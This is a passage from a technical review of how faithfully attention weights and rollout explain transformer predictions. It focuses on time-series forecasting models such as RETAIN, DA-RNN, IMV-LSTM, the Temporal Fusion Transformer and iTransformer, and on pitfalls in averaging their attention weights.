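In recent comparisons, rollout mostly does worse than methods that use more of the network, though not always by much. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) studied models that reason about images and tested each method by removing the parts it ranked highest from correctly answered examples. Rollout scored 0.429, where lower is better, compared with 0.380 for AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation adapted to attention, and 0.344 for VTRACE, the best method. Two other methods did worse than rollout. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) tested raw attention and rollout on text classifiers up to the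 size of Llama-2, and its own activation-based method did better than both.

Altering words normally changes the attention weights, which might make the original weights look worse than they are. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) therefore reused the original weights while altering the words, and several methods still beat raw attention.

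Rollout also has a reputation for stability. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) confirms this for a vision transformer but reports that the maps were nearly flat, and a map that barely distinguishes between inputs has little room to change. Rollout scored −0.023 on one of the paper's faithfulness measures, but the other methods also scored near zero, so the result reflects the measure more than rollout.

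The most useful recent test for choosing between rules is *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), which uses a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. The researchers removed image patches in order of score and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, where lower is better. A random order gave 0.512, last-layer attention 0.407 and rollout 0.413, so multiplying through the layers did not help. A gradient-weighted rollout did much better at 0.336, but when its maps were averaged over the three classes, it scored 0.409, about the same as last-layer attention. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that part of the advantage comes from knowing which class to explain. The averaged version also used absolute gradients instead of dropping negative products, so the loss of sign may explain some of the difference. GMAR, another way to combine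 gradient weighting with rollout, scored 0.445 even with the class known, which is worse than last-layer attention.

Their classifier was right only 57% of the time, and the test set had 116 scans. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, got a better result for rollout on maps of semiconductor wafer defects. It scored 0.211 on a similar removal test, which they attribute partly to its use of all twelve layers. A method that ignores the model's internals and tries 4,000 random masks scored about 0.1. When they blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, the ranking of the model and explanation pairs reversed.

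For multivariate time series, *HealthCAT* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds scores across layers instead of multiplying the layers. Its transformer predicts a health indicator from a week of hourly activity data or a night of minute-by-minute sensor readings. In each layer, the method averages the heads, then multiplies each time step's attention weight by its hidden state and by the gradient of the class score with respect to that hidden state. The resulting scores depend on the class and can be negative. Adding them across layers assumes that the hidden state at 3 p.m. still represents 3 p.m. in the last layer, which is the assumption that rollout was meant to remove. In masking experiments, the selected time steps carried significantly more predictive information than randomly chosen ones. Outperforming random selection is a weak test, which last-layer attention also passed in the breast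 MRI study.

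## Forecasting models that weight time steps and variables separately

Neither time weights nor variable weights alone can show both which variables mattered and when. Since 2016, several research groups have built models that aim to show both, and most present their model as interpretable by design. But the weights refer to quite different things across models. A variable weight may multiply a single raw reading, or a vector that already contains a whole window of several variables.

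Suppose a model forecasts the next hour's electricity demand from the past 24 hours of demand, temperature and wind speed. This example follows one input, the temperature reading at lag 5, to the output.

### RETAIN

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, wanted to predict heart failure from health records and still see which entries mattered. The time steps in their data are visits, about 54 per patient, and the input for each visit marks which of 615 groups of diagnoses, medications and procedures it includes. De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention*, adapted the model to forecast blood glucose, a continuous quantity. In their version, the electricity forecast would work like this:

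1. Multiply the readings $x_j$ of each hour $j$ by a learned matrix to get an embedding, $v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$.
2. Run a recurrent network over the embeddings, compute one score per hour from its hidden states, and apply a softmax to get the time weights $\alpha_j$.
3. Run a second recurrent network over the same embeddings to get a gate vector $\boldsymbol\beta_j$ for each hour, with one number between −1 and 1 for every coordinate of the embedding.
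4. Multiply and add: $c = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\boldsymbol\beta_j \odot v_j$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.
5. Compute the forecast $\hat y = w^{\top} c + b$.

The temperature reading at lag 5 enters only its own hour's embedding, so that hour's time weight multiplies only that hour's data. This is an advantage over attention on recurrent hidden states. But the same weight also multiplies the hour's demand and wind speed, and the gates don't separate the three variables either, because each coordinate of the embedding usually combines all of them.

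To get back to a single variable, one needs a formula. For given weights and gates, the remaining steps are linear, so apart from the constant $b$ the forecast splits exactly into one contribution for each reading:

$$\omega_{jk} = \alpha_j\; w^{\top}\big(\boldsymbol\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\; x_{jk}$$

Here $k$ is the variable and $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is its column in the embedding matrix. The formula multiplies together the time weight, the gates, the embedding, the output weights and the reading.

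Take a small case with two hours and two variables, in which each variable has its own coordinate and both output weights are 10:

| Hour | Time weight | Variable | Gate | Reading | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| newest | 0.8 | demand | 0.1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| newest | 0.8 | temperature | −0.5 | 1 | −4.0 |
| older | 0.2 | demand | 0.9 | 3 | 5.4 |
| older | 0.2 | temperature | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0 |

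The contributions add up to 3.0. The newest hour has four times the weight of the older one, yet it lowers the forecast by 2.4 overall, while the older hour raises it by 5.4. Choi and colleagues say that the visits that contribute can be found by looking for the largest time weights, and that the full formula is needed only to explain why a visit has influence. The example shows that choosing visits by time weight alone can pick the wrong ones.

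A contribution also depends on what an input value of zero means. For medical codes, zero means the code is absent, which is a sensible baseline. For standardised temperatures, zero is the average, so a temperature near the average gets almost no contribution, even if the forecast depends heavily on it being near average.

### What the contribution formula leaves out

The formula treats the weights and gates as fixed, as Choi and colleagues state, although the recurrent networks compute them from the same readings. A change in one reading therefore affects the forecast in three ways:

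$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_{jk}} = \alpha_j\, w^{\top}\big(\boldsymbol\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big) + \sum_l \frac{\partial \alpha_l}{\partial x_{jk}}\, w^{\top}\big(\boldsymbol\beta_l \odot v_l\big) + \sum_l \alpha_l\, w^{\top}\Big(\frac{\partial \boldsymbol\beta_l}{\partial x_{jk}} \odot v_l\Big)$$

The contribution formula keeps only the first term. The second is the reading's effect through the time weights, and the third is its effect through the gates.

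In the example, the formula implies that setting the newest temperature to zero would raise the forecast by 4.0, from 3.0 to 7.0. But suppose this change also makes the first network give both hours a weight of 0.5. The forecast then rises by 11.5, to 14.5, which is almost three times the predicted increase. A reading whose gate is closed contributes exactly zero, but it can still shift the weights on all the other readings.

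The direction in which the networks process the sequence determines which scores and gates a reading can change. In the original model, they run from the newest visit to the oldest, so an entry can change the scores and gates of its own visit and of all earlier ones. De Bois and colleagues found no benefit in the reversed order and ran the networks forwards, so an old glucose reading can change the scores and gates of every later step.

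De Bois and colleagues conclude from the contributions that the model does not use values more than an hour old when it forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. But small contributions show only that old values add little directly. The old values may still help set the weights on recent ones, and testing this would require altering the old values and rerunning the model. De Bois and colleagues also observed that the model's behaviour changes when a meal or an insulin dose arrives, and that the patient's state before the event then becomes particularly important. This suggests that events act partly through the weights and gates.

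### DA-RNN

Qin, Song and colleagues (2017), in *A Dual-Stage Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network for Time Series Prediction*, put variable weights before a recurrent network and time weights after it. For each hour $t$ and variable $k$, their model, DA-RNN, computes the score

$$e_t^k = u^{\top}\tanh\big(W\,[h_{t-1}; s_{t-1}] + U x^k\big)$$

where $h_{t-1}$ and $s_{t-1}$ are the hidden state and memory of an LSTM encoder after the previous hour, and $x^k$ is the variable's entire window. A softmax over the variables gives the variable weights $\beta_t^k$, and the encoder receives $\beta_t^k x_t^k$ in place of each reading. (Qin and colleagues use the letters alpha and beta the other way round.)

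At this point the weight on the temperature at lag 5 multiplies only that reading. Of the other models in this section, only the Temporal Fusion Transformer has weights that refer to such a specific input. The size of the lag-5 weight still depends on much more than that reading, including the temperatures at lags 4 to 1, because the score uses the whole window.

As with value vectors of different lengths, a small weight doesn't necessarily mean a reading is unimportant, because the encoder multiplies the weighted reading by learned coefficients. Comparing one variable's weight between hours is safer in this respect, because the coefficients stay the same.

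The encoder then mixes everything. Its hidden state $h_t$ depends on the weighted readings of all the variables up to hour $t$. A second LSTM, the decoder, applies time weights to these states and takes their weighted sum as its context:

$$c_t = \sum_i \alpha_t^i h_i$$

Multiplying the variable weight by the time-step weight can misstate how much a reading such as "temperature at lag 5" influenced the forecast. The product would work as a score only if the reading affected the forecast through the hidden state at lag 5 alone. But the encoder can carry the reading on to the hidden state at lag 1. If the decoder puts all its weight on lag 1, the product for lag 5 is zero even though the reading may have determined the forecast.

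Past values of the target series get no variable weight. In the electricity example, the decoder would combine each past demand value directly with the context vector. These past values can be very informative. In one experiment, Qin and colleagues estimated the NASDAQ 100 index each minute from the prices of 81 of its companies, including prices from that same minute. ARIMA, a standard statistical model that used only the index's own past, had an average error of 0.018%. DA-RNN reduced this to 0.004%. The stock prices clearly helped, but a map of the 81 variable weights leaves out the index's own past, which already gives a close estimate by itself.

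Qin and colleagues supported their claim that the model "can also be easily interpreted" by adding 81 randomly shuffled series, which received smaller weights than the originals. This is some evidence against gross errors in the weights, but it doesn't show that they rank the real series correctly.

### IMV-LSTM

Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, object that DA-RNN and RETAIN build attention on hidden states that mix all the variables, which makes the weights biased measures of a variable's importance. The objection applies well to DA-RNN's time weights but only partly to RETAIN, whose weights are computed from such hidden states but not applied to them.

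Their own model, IMV-LSTM, gives every variable its own hidden state. At each step the new content for variable $n$ comes from that variable alone:

$$j_t^n = \tanh\big(W^n h_{t-1}^n + U^n x_t^n + b^n\big)$$

The two versions of the model differ in how they compute the LSTM's gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that scale what the network stores, keeps and passes on. The gates for temperature depend only on temperature in IMV-Tensor, but on the current readings and previous hidden states of all the variables in IMV-Full.

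In IMV-Full, each variable's hidden state stops representing that variable alone at the first gate. Guo and colleagues argue that the gates preserve the content's organisation by variable because they only scale it, but scaling can transmit information. Suppose the new content for temperature is 0.5, and the gate that admits it is 0.9 in windy hours and 0.1 in calm ones. The network then stores 0.45 or 0.05 for the same temperature, so the hidden state labelled "temperature" also depends on the wind, as does any weight that multiplies it.

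After the last step, both versions compute time weights separately for each variable and take a weighted sum of its hidden states, $g^n = \sum_t \alpha_t^n h_t^n$. A small network turns $g^n$ and the variable's last hidden state $h_T^n$ into a forecast $\mu_n$. A second network gives each variable a score based on the same two vectors, and a softmax over these scores gives the variable weights. The final forecast is

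$$\hat y = \sum_n \beta_n\, \mu_n$$

In IMV-Tensor, $\mu_n$ is a forecast of demand from one variable's history, in the same units as demand, so the variable's weight $\beta_n$ is easy to interpret. Suppose demand's own history gives a forecast of 520 megawatts, temperature gives 560 and wind speed gives 500, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The final forecast is 530. Because each variable's score depends only on its own hidden states, removing temperature and rescaling the other weights gives exactly what the model would compute without it, about 517. Temperature therefore raised the forecast by about 13 megawatts. Its weighted term of 168 megawatts is a poor measure of this effect, because the other variables would have supplied most of that amount if temperature had been removed.

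The same calculation is not exact for IMV-Full, where removing temperature would also change the gates of the other variables.

Even IMV-Tensor separates time steps less cleanly than variables. The hidden state at lag 5 contains information about the temperature at lag 5 and some about earlier temperatures. Later hidden states also carry information about the lag-5 reading, including the last one, which enters the forecast without a time weight. The lag-5 reading can therefore strongly influence the forecast even when the time weight at lag 5 is near zero.

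Keeping the variables apart did not reduce accuracy in the tests by Guo and colleagues. The table gives the root mean squared error on air pollution in Beijing, the output of an Italian solar plant and indoor temperature:

| Model | Air pollution | Solar output | Indoor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | 31.12 | 250.69 | 0.048 |
| DA-RNN | 25.31 | 163.29 | 0.019 |
| IMV-Full | 24.47 | 157.32 | 0.015 |
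| IMV-Tensor | 24.29 | 156.32 | 0.009 |

The group that designed the winning model produced these results. RETAIN did much better in the glucose study, where it was almost as accurate as an ordinary LSTM. Still, the version with the most readable variable weights was also the most accurate, which is encouraging. IMV-Tensor is likely to be weak when the target depends on two variables jointly, because they can interact only through the final weighted sum. Guo and colleagues leave such interactions to future work.

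They also warn against reading variable importance directly from the attention weights of single cases, because those weights varied so much that the variables were hard to rank. To measure importance across a whole dataset, they learn a separate set of scores during training.

### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that takes three kinds of variables: those with known future values, such as holidays, those known only for the past, and those that never change, such as a shop's location. Each group has its own selection weights, which sum to one. A weight of 0.3 among two fixed variables therefore cannot be compared with a weight of 0.3 among ten variables known only for the past.

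For the past variables at step $t$, the model computes

$$\tilde\xi_t = \sum_k \beta_t^k\, \tilde\xi_t^{\,k}$$

where $\tilde\xi_t^{\,k}$ is a vector that a small network produces from variable $k$'s reading at that step. Each variable has its own small network, so the vector for the temperature at lag 5 contains only that reading. Another network computes the weights $\beta_t^k$ from all the past variables at that step together, along with the fixed variables. A change in wind speed can therefore raise or lower the weight on temperature.

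Each small network ends with layer normalisation, so its output has a standard size apart from a learned rescaling. This limits the problem of large weights on very short vectors, but it also gives a vector of normal length to a variable whose reading never changes. That variable can have a large selection weight and add the same vector to every forecast, even though it provides no information about the current situation.

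The reading no longer has its own weight once the model adds up the selected vectors. An LSTM then processes the sums, so the vectors at lag 4 and at the hours being forecast can also contain the temperature from lag 5. The model applies attention over time only after the LSTM, in a single layer.

The heads of this layer share their value vectors. With $H$ heads and shared value vectors in the rows of $V$, the layer computes

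$$\Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h\Big)\, V\, W_H$$

Only the average of the heads' weights affects the result. If one head gives lag 5 a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, the layer behaves exactly like one head that gives it 0.5. Lim and colleagues made this change so that the averaged weights would be meaningful. It solves the problem of combining heads but doesn't undo the mixing that happened in the LSTM.

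**Gated skips.** The model can also go around its attention layer. At several points it combines a new layer's output $u$ with what came before, $p$, in this way:

$$\text{LayerNorm}\big(p + \sigma(g) \odot u\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ produces gates between 0 and 1, and a layer whose gates are close to zero has almost no effect. One skip connection bypasses only the attention layer, and another runs from the LSTM's output past everything that follows it, almost to the final forecast. The attention weights sum to one even when the gates have shut the attention layer off. The time map can then show a sharp peak at lag 24 that is irrelevant to the forecast, while the temperature reading at lag 5 reaches the forecast through the LSTM.

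Anyone who plots these time weights should therefore also record the gates or, better, compare the length of $\sigma(g) \odot u$ with that of $p$. The weights aren't worth interpreting for forecasts in which the attention path is almost closed.

Lim and colleagues tested how much each part of the model helps by replacing it and retraining. Replacing the case-by-case variable weights with coefficients shared by all cases raised the loss for the 90th percentile forecast by 4.1% on average. The LSTM and the attention layer, which connect time steps, mattered more, with average increases of over 6% and over 20% on some datasets. The LSTM was critical for three datasets, but on electricity consumption, removing it improved the median forecast, and attention mattered more. The electricity model's attention weights over time are therefore a better candidate for an explanation than those of the other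 models.

Judging by the 4.1%, variation in the selection weights from case to case adds little accuracy on average, though a variable's importance may still be real. Differences between two cases' variable maps therefore need separate evidence before anyone bases an explanation on them.

### iTransformer: one vector per variable

The models so far read the data one time step at a time. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *iTransformer*, instead turn each variable's whole window into one vector, as a transformer for text does with a word:

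$$h_n^0 = \text{Embedding}(X_{:,n})$$

Self-attention then runs between variables, and the feed-forward network processes each variable separately. After the last layer, the model projects each variable's vector to that variable's future values.

The model's first step is an embedding that combines the temperature at lag 5 with the other 23 temperatures, so no attention weight refers to a single lag. The attention map has a row and a column for every variable. The row for demand shows the shares of demand, temperature and wind speed in the update of demand's vector. Each head in each layer has its own map, with nine cells for three variables and 103,041 for the 321 customers of a common electricity benchmark.

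In the first layer, the weight in the temperature column multiplies a vector made from temperature alone. From the second layer on, wind speed's vector also contains some temperature information, so demand can receive that information through its weight on wind speed. The residual connection is at least as important. It adds each variable's own vector to the result regardless of the weights, so a small weight in demand's own column doesn't mean that demand's past matters little.

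This path accounts for much of the model's accuracy. When Liu, Hu and colleagues removed attention and retrained the model, the mean squared error rose by 3 to 12%, from 0.178 to 0.193 on electricity, from 0.428 to 0.461 on traffic, from 0.258 to 0.265 on weather and from 0.233 to 0.261 on solar energy. The attention map describes only what the model adds to a forecast of each variable from its own past.

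Their claim of "enhanced interpretability" rests on a comparison with correlations. In one solar energy example, the first layer's map resembled the correlations between the series in the past window, and the last layer's map resembled those in the future window. One example is little evidence, and correlation is the wrong standard for the claim about influence. If two neighbouring solar plants are almost perfectly correlated, the second adds hardly anything to a forecast that already uses the first one's past, so a faithful map could give the second a weight near zero.

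Variable vectors became common anyway. *VarDrop* (2025) calls them a "prevalent technique" in forecasting since iTransformer, and *Uncertainty-Aware Joint Generative Modeling of Fault Event Sequences and Sensor Time Series* (2026) uses them for 61 variables from solar plants. The interpretability claim has also spread. *Quantum Neural Network Architectures for Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2025) repeats that iTransformer captures correlations "in an interpretable way" but replaces its attention with a quantum layer.

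### How much trained models rely on attention

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, compared iTransformer with PatchTST, a transformer that handles each variable separately and attends over patches (16 consecutive time steps in this study). In trained models, they set the output of either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers to zero and measured the rise in forecasting error on eight datasets.

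Removing attention from PatchTST worsened its forecasts, on average, 0.45 times as much as removing the feed-forward layers. For iTransformer, the ratio was 1.32. This suggests that attention maps describe a more important component in iTransformer, although it relied more on its feed-forward layers on four of the eight datasets. The comparison is not fully controlled, since PatchTST received 336 past time steps as input and iTransformer only 96.

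As with the text classifiers in the 2019 dispute, changing attention in the trained model reduced accuracy more than retraining the model with the change. Setting attention to zero in a trained PatchTST raised the error by 14.4%, but training the model without attention from the start raised it by only 2.0%, so a model with no attention map can be almost as accurate. Kim and Kim add that part of the 14.4% may come from giving later layers inputs that did not occur in training.

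They also trained simple linear classifiers on the hidden states of PatchTST to find where properties such as a patch's volatility become easy to read off. The feed-forward layer's gain was about three times that of attention, which suggests that some of the model's processing cannot be seen in any attention map. Even a correct time weight on a patch would not show whether the model responded to the patch's level, trend or roughness.

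### CrossScaleNet

*Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (Delibasoglu and Heintz, 2025) acknowledges that attention can reflect positional bias instead of importance, and proposes CrossScaleNet, a model intended to produce weights that reflect importance better. CrossScaleNet processes the input window at several scales. The first scale produces a preliminary forecast without attention. At the other scales, the model compares the input with this forecast to compute attention between patches and between the steps within each patch.

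A high weight therefore marks a part of the window that fits the preliminary forecast in some learned sense. That part may well be what mattered, but the weights don't cover the layers that produced the preliminary forecast. The preliminary forecast also goes straight into the final layer, alongside the forecasts of the other scales. If the first scale contributes most of the final forecast, the map explains only a correction to that forecast.

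Each patch contains all the variables, so a single weight covers the temperature at lag 5 together with demand and wind speed. The model therefore offers less detail than RETAIN, even though its attention is more elaborate. Delibasoglu and Heintz leave separating the target from the other variables to future work.

Their comparison with other models on synthetic data favours CrossScaleNet, but part of it is unfair. They report that iTransformer's attention map fails to identify the important time steps. Both axes of the original iTransformer's map represent variables, so the map cannot identify time steps, however well the model works.

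The table shows what each weight refers to. The last column covers the input values, which in all of these models can also affect the forecast by changing the weights.

| Model | Weight | What it multiplies | Mixed in beforehand | Paths that avoid the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | time | embedding of one step, after gating | all variables at that step | none |
| DA-RNN | variable | one reading | nothing | the target's own past |
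| DA-RNN | time | encoder's hidden state | all weighted variables, all steps so far | the target's own past |
| IMV-Tensor | time | one variable's hidden state | that variable's earlier readings | the variable's last hidden state |
| IMV-Tensor | variable | forecast from one variable | that variable's whole window | none |
| IMV-Full | time | one variable's hidden state | earlier readings; other variables through the gates | the variable's last hidden state |
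| IMV-Full | variable | forecast labelled with one variable | its whole window; other variables through the gates | none |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | variable | vector of one variable at one step | nothing | none |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | time | vector of one step | all variables, earlier steps, fixed inputs | gated skips around attention |
| iTransformer, first layer | variable | vector of one variable | that variable's whole window | residual connection |
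| iTransformer, later layers | variable | vector labelled with one variable | its whole window and other variables | residual connection |
| CrossScaleNet | time | a patch, or a step within it | all variables; for patches, all their steps | the first scale's forecast |

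## Averaging weights over time steps, variables and cases

A Temporal Fusion Transformer that reads a week of hourly data on five variables computes 840 variable weights for a single forecast, plus its time weights. Nobody can inspect that many numbers for thousands of forecasts, so published results are usually averages, such as a weight of 0.21 for temperature. These averages depend on what the analyst multiplied, summed and averaged, and in which order. Different choices can reverse a ranking for the same model.

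### Multiplying before summing

Suppose a model has two time steps and two variables, A and B:

| | Newer step | Older step | Plain average | Time-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time weight | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Variable weight of A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Variable weight of B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

The plain average ranks A first because it counts both steps equally. But the model gives the newer step nine times as much weight as the older one, and B dominates at the newer step. To take this into account, one multiplies each variable weight by the time weight of its step and then adds up the products:

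$$s_k = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\beta_{jk}$$

This ranks B first. The four products (0.18, 0.72, 0.09 and 0.01) add up to one, and the products within each step add up to that step's time weight, so these joint scores can be summed by variable or by time.

Lim and colleagues summarise the Temporal Fusion Transformer's variable weights without multiplying them by time weights. A variable whose weights are large only at old time steps can therefore look important even if the attention layer ignores those steps. Multiplying would only partly solve the problem, because the model's LSTM mixes information across time steps before the time weights apply. For such models, one can rank the variables with and without the time weights and treat any ranking that changes as undecided.

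IMV-LSTM has a separate set of time weights for each variable. Averaging them over variables without using the variable weights counts ignored variables as much as the others. *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions* (Barić, Fumić and colleagues, 2021) reports that the time weights were usually uneven only for variables with high variable weights. An unweighted average would therefore flatten the few informative patterns.

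The time and variable weights should also be multiplied before averaging over cases. Suppose that in one forecast, lag 1 has a time weight of 0.9 and temperature has a variable weight of 0.9 at that lag, while in another forecast both weights are 0.1. The average of the two products is 0.41, but the product of the two average weights is 0.25.

### Contributions that cancel out

Some scores, such as the contributions calculated for RETAIN, can be positive or negative. If temperature raises one day's forecast by 2 and lowers another's by 2, its average contribution is 0 and its average absolute contribution is 2. The absolute average is the right measure of how strongly the model uses temperature over many forecasts. The signed average shows whether temperature raised or lowered the forecasts on balance, which can help explain why the predicted total for a whole winter was so high. A signed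 average near zero can mean that the model doesn't use the variable or that the variable has strong effects in both directions, so it should not be reported alone.

Cancellation within a single forecast differs from cancellation across forecasts because it can reflect how the model uses a variable. A contribution of +2 from the temperature at lag 1 and −2 from the temperature at lag 2 may mean that the model responds to changes in temperature, and that the temperature was steady. Temperature then had no net effect on this forecast, although the absolute values of its contributions add up to 4. To measure a variable's overall importance, it therefore makes sense to add its signed contributions within each forecast, then average the absolute values of these sums over forecasts.

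In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) compute global scores by summing absolute SHAP values over all cases and converting the totals to percentages. A SHAP value measures how much a feature changes the prediction on average when added to different subsets of the other features.

Averaging signed effects across patients can hide an influential input. *OmniTFT* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Temporal Fusion Transformer to forecast vital signs and laboratory results in intensive care. Creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle, was one of the model's most influential inputs, but it lowered the heart-rate forecast for some patients and raised it for others. These effects were roughly symmetrical, so a signed average would make creatine kinase look irrelevant.

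Raw attention weights have no sign, so their averages have none either. In *A Temporal Fusion Transformer for Long-term Explainable Prediction of Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Caldas and Soares (2022) acknowledge this limit for the variable weights in their model.

### Aligning by lag or by calendar date

A model that makes a new forecast every hour from the past 24 hours reads each measurement 24 times, first at lag 1 and finally at lag 24. Averaging the weights at each lag across all forecasts shows how far back the model usually attends. Averaging the weights given to all readings from a particular date, such as the day of a storm, shows how much the model used those readings.

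Averaging weights by lag can give a very different result from averaging them by day of the week. For example, a model that forecasts each day from the previous seven might always put 0.7 of its weight on the most recent Sunday and 0.05 on each of the other days. Sunday is at lag 1 in Monday's forecast and at lag 2 in Tuesday's, so averaging by lag over a whole week of forecasts gives every lag about 0.14, as if the model weighted all days equally. Averaging by day of the week recovers the 0.7 for Sunday. If a model instead always puts its weight on the day exactly seven days back, the average by lag has a sharp peak and the average by weekday is flat.

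Caldas and Soares used 42 days of data to forecast the number of non-urgent patients in Portuguese emergency departments over the next 28 days. They averaged the attention weights over all predictions and found that recent days got more weight, with spikes that they attributed to weekends. This interpretation requires the averaged forecasts to start on the same day of the week. If the starting days varied, spikes a week apart would mean that the model gives more weight to lags of whole weeks, regardless of the day of the week.

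Seasons cause a similar problem over longer windows. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) shows the distribution of a river-flow model's attention weights for each month before the forecast. In a snow-fed catchment, winter precipitation might matter at a lag of three months for a spring forecast and six months for a summer one. A plot by lag would spread that one dependence over several months, so separate plots for each season would be more informative.

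A model that forecasts several steps at once adds another choice. In the Temporal Fusion Transformer, each future step has its own set of time weights, and Lim and colleagues average them separately:

$$\bar\alpha(n,\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha(t,n,\tau)$$

Here $t$ is the time at which the model makes the forecast, $n$ is a position relative to $t$, and the horizon $\tau$ is the number of steps ahead. If an hourly model always attends most to the value 24 hours before the hour it is predicting, its attention peaks at $n=-19$ for a horizon of 5 hours and at $n=-4$ for a horizon of 20, so averaging over horizons would blur the peak.

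Lim and colleagues plot the average patterns for horizons of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps. For one-step forecasts, they also show the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the weight at each position. The weights peaked at daily intervals on the electricity and traffic data. On the retail data, they had a weaker weekly pattern and were concentrated on the last few days.

Dates near the beginning or end of the data appear in fewer windows than the rest. When aligning by date, one should therefore divide each date's summed attention weight by the number of windows that contain it, or leave out dates with incomplete coverage.

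### Variables measured at different rates

Summing weights over time favours variables with many measurements. Suppose a model gives one weight to each measurement, and a 24-hour window contains 24 heart-rate readings with weights of 0.03 and four creatinine results with weights of 0.07. Heart rate has the larger total, 0.72 against 0.28, but each creatinine result gets more than twice the weight of a heart-rate reading. The total shows how much weight the model gives to heart rate as a whole, and the average per measurement shows how much it gives to one new result.

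This difference is realistic for hospital data. Xu and colleagues place vital signs on a 10-minute grid and laboratory results on a 2-hour grid, so a vital sign can have twelve values for each value of a laboratory test.

Putting every variable on the same time grid gives each one the same number of values, but many of those values may be estimates. Li and Padman (2025), in *Chain-of-Influence*, divided the first 48 hours of intensive care into one-hour steps and estimated the missing values statistically. Heart rate was missing 27.5% of the time and creatinine 93.1%. An average weight over all 48 hours would therefore reflect mostly measured values for heart rate and mostly estimated ones for creatinine. It is better to average the weights for measured and estimated values separately. If creatinine's weight is just as high in hours without a blood test as in hours with one, the model is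 probably not responding to new results.

### Comparing a weight with an even share

To compare weights from groups of different sizes, one can divide each weight by the even share, which is 1/n in a group of n variables. The retail model of Lim and colleagues has 9 fixed variables, 11 past ones and 8 with known future values, so the even shares are 0.111, 0.091 and 0.125.

The month is both a past and a future input, with median weights of 0.122 and 0.155. The future weight is larger, but it is 1.24 times an even share among the future inputs, while the past weight is 1.34 times an even share among the past inputs. Lim and colleagues highlight every weight above 0.1 in their table, including the 0.116 for the day of the month as a future input, which is below an even share.

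Dividing by the even share corrects for a group's size but doesn't show how much the group matters to the forecast. Caldas and Soares point out that the weights of past, future and fixed variables are not comparable, because separate networks produce them. Combining the groups' weights doesn't solve this either. Hertel and colleagues trained a Temporal Fusion Transformer on artificial data for which they could calculate reference importances. Neither the past weights, the future weights nor a linear combination of the two resembled those importances.

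A variable that is alone in its group always gets a weight of 1, however the model uses it. In the electricity model of Lim and colleagues, the customer's identity number is the only fixed input and gets 1.000 at all three percentiles. *Spatially-Enhanced Temporal Fusion Transformer* (2025) describes a variant for simulating physical systems and includes an example with a single observed input, whose importance is always 1.0. These weights contain no information and should not appear in an importance chart.

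Time weights need the same comparison when the number of available positions varies. The retail model uses 90 days of history, and a forecast for a later day can also attend to the days between it and the start of the forecast. The number of positions therefore rises from 92 at one day ahead to 121 at thirty days ahead. The even share drops by about a quarter, so a peak of 0.04 is a larger multiple of that share at the longer horizon.

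Weights close to an even share do not support a ranking. Guo and colleagues list the average DA-RNN weights of 16 variables for forecasting indoor temperature, which range from 0.0594 to 0.0657. An even share would be 0.0625, so the highest weight is only about 5% above it. Room humidity comes last in this list but first in IMV-LSTM's list for the same data, with an importance of 0.339. DA-RNN's weights hardly distinguish between the variables, so this difference is not a disagreement between two clear rankings.

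Small differences between average weights can also be meaningless because the weights vary between training runs. Barić and colleagues trained a model called seq2graph on five artificial series that did not influence one another. The forecast of each series should have given nearly all the weight to that series' own past. Instead, the mean variable weights over three runs were between 0.18 and 0.22, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so they could not be distinguished from an even share of 0.2.

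An even share doesn't help when comparing different kinds of model, because their internal scores measure different things. *Short-Term Solar Proton Event Prediction with Energetic Electrons* (2026) compares a transformer with a decision-tree method by shuffling the same groups of input series in both models and measuring how much worse the predictions become, rather than using either model's own scores.

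### Correlated variables

When two variables carry nearly the same information, a model can use either one or both. If two thermometers stand side by side, one training run might give them weights of 0.4 and 0, another 0 and 0.4, and a third 0.2 each. The model depends on temperature to the same degree in all three runs, but ranking the variables individually would place the first thermometer high in the first run, last in the second and somewhere in the middle in the third.

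The NASDAQ 100 data used by Guo and colleagues include FOXA and FOX, the prices of two share classes of the same company, which normally move almost together. FOXA has the second-highest importance of all the input series, 0.145, while FOX has 0.0002, evidently because the model needed only one of them. In their data on air pollution in Beijing, dew point and air pressure are related to each other and to pollution, and pressure got a high importance. Guo and colleagues explain this result in the same way, saying that one of the two was enough for an accurate forecast.

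A low weight is weak evidence that a variable is irrelevant if a related variable has a high weight. In the river-flow model, minimum and maximum temperature got little weight compared with shortwave radiation. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* treats this as a difference in importance. But radiation and temperature rise and fall together over the year, so the model may have got much of its information about temperature from radiation.

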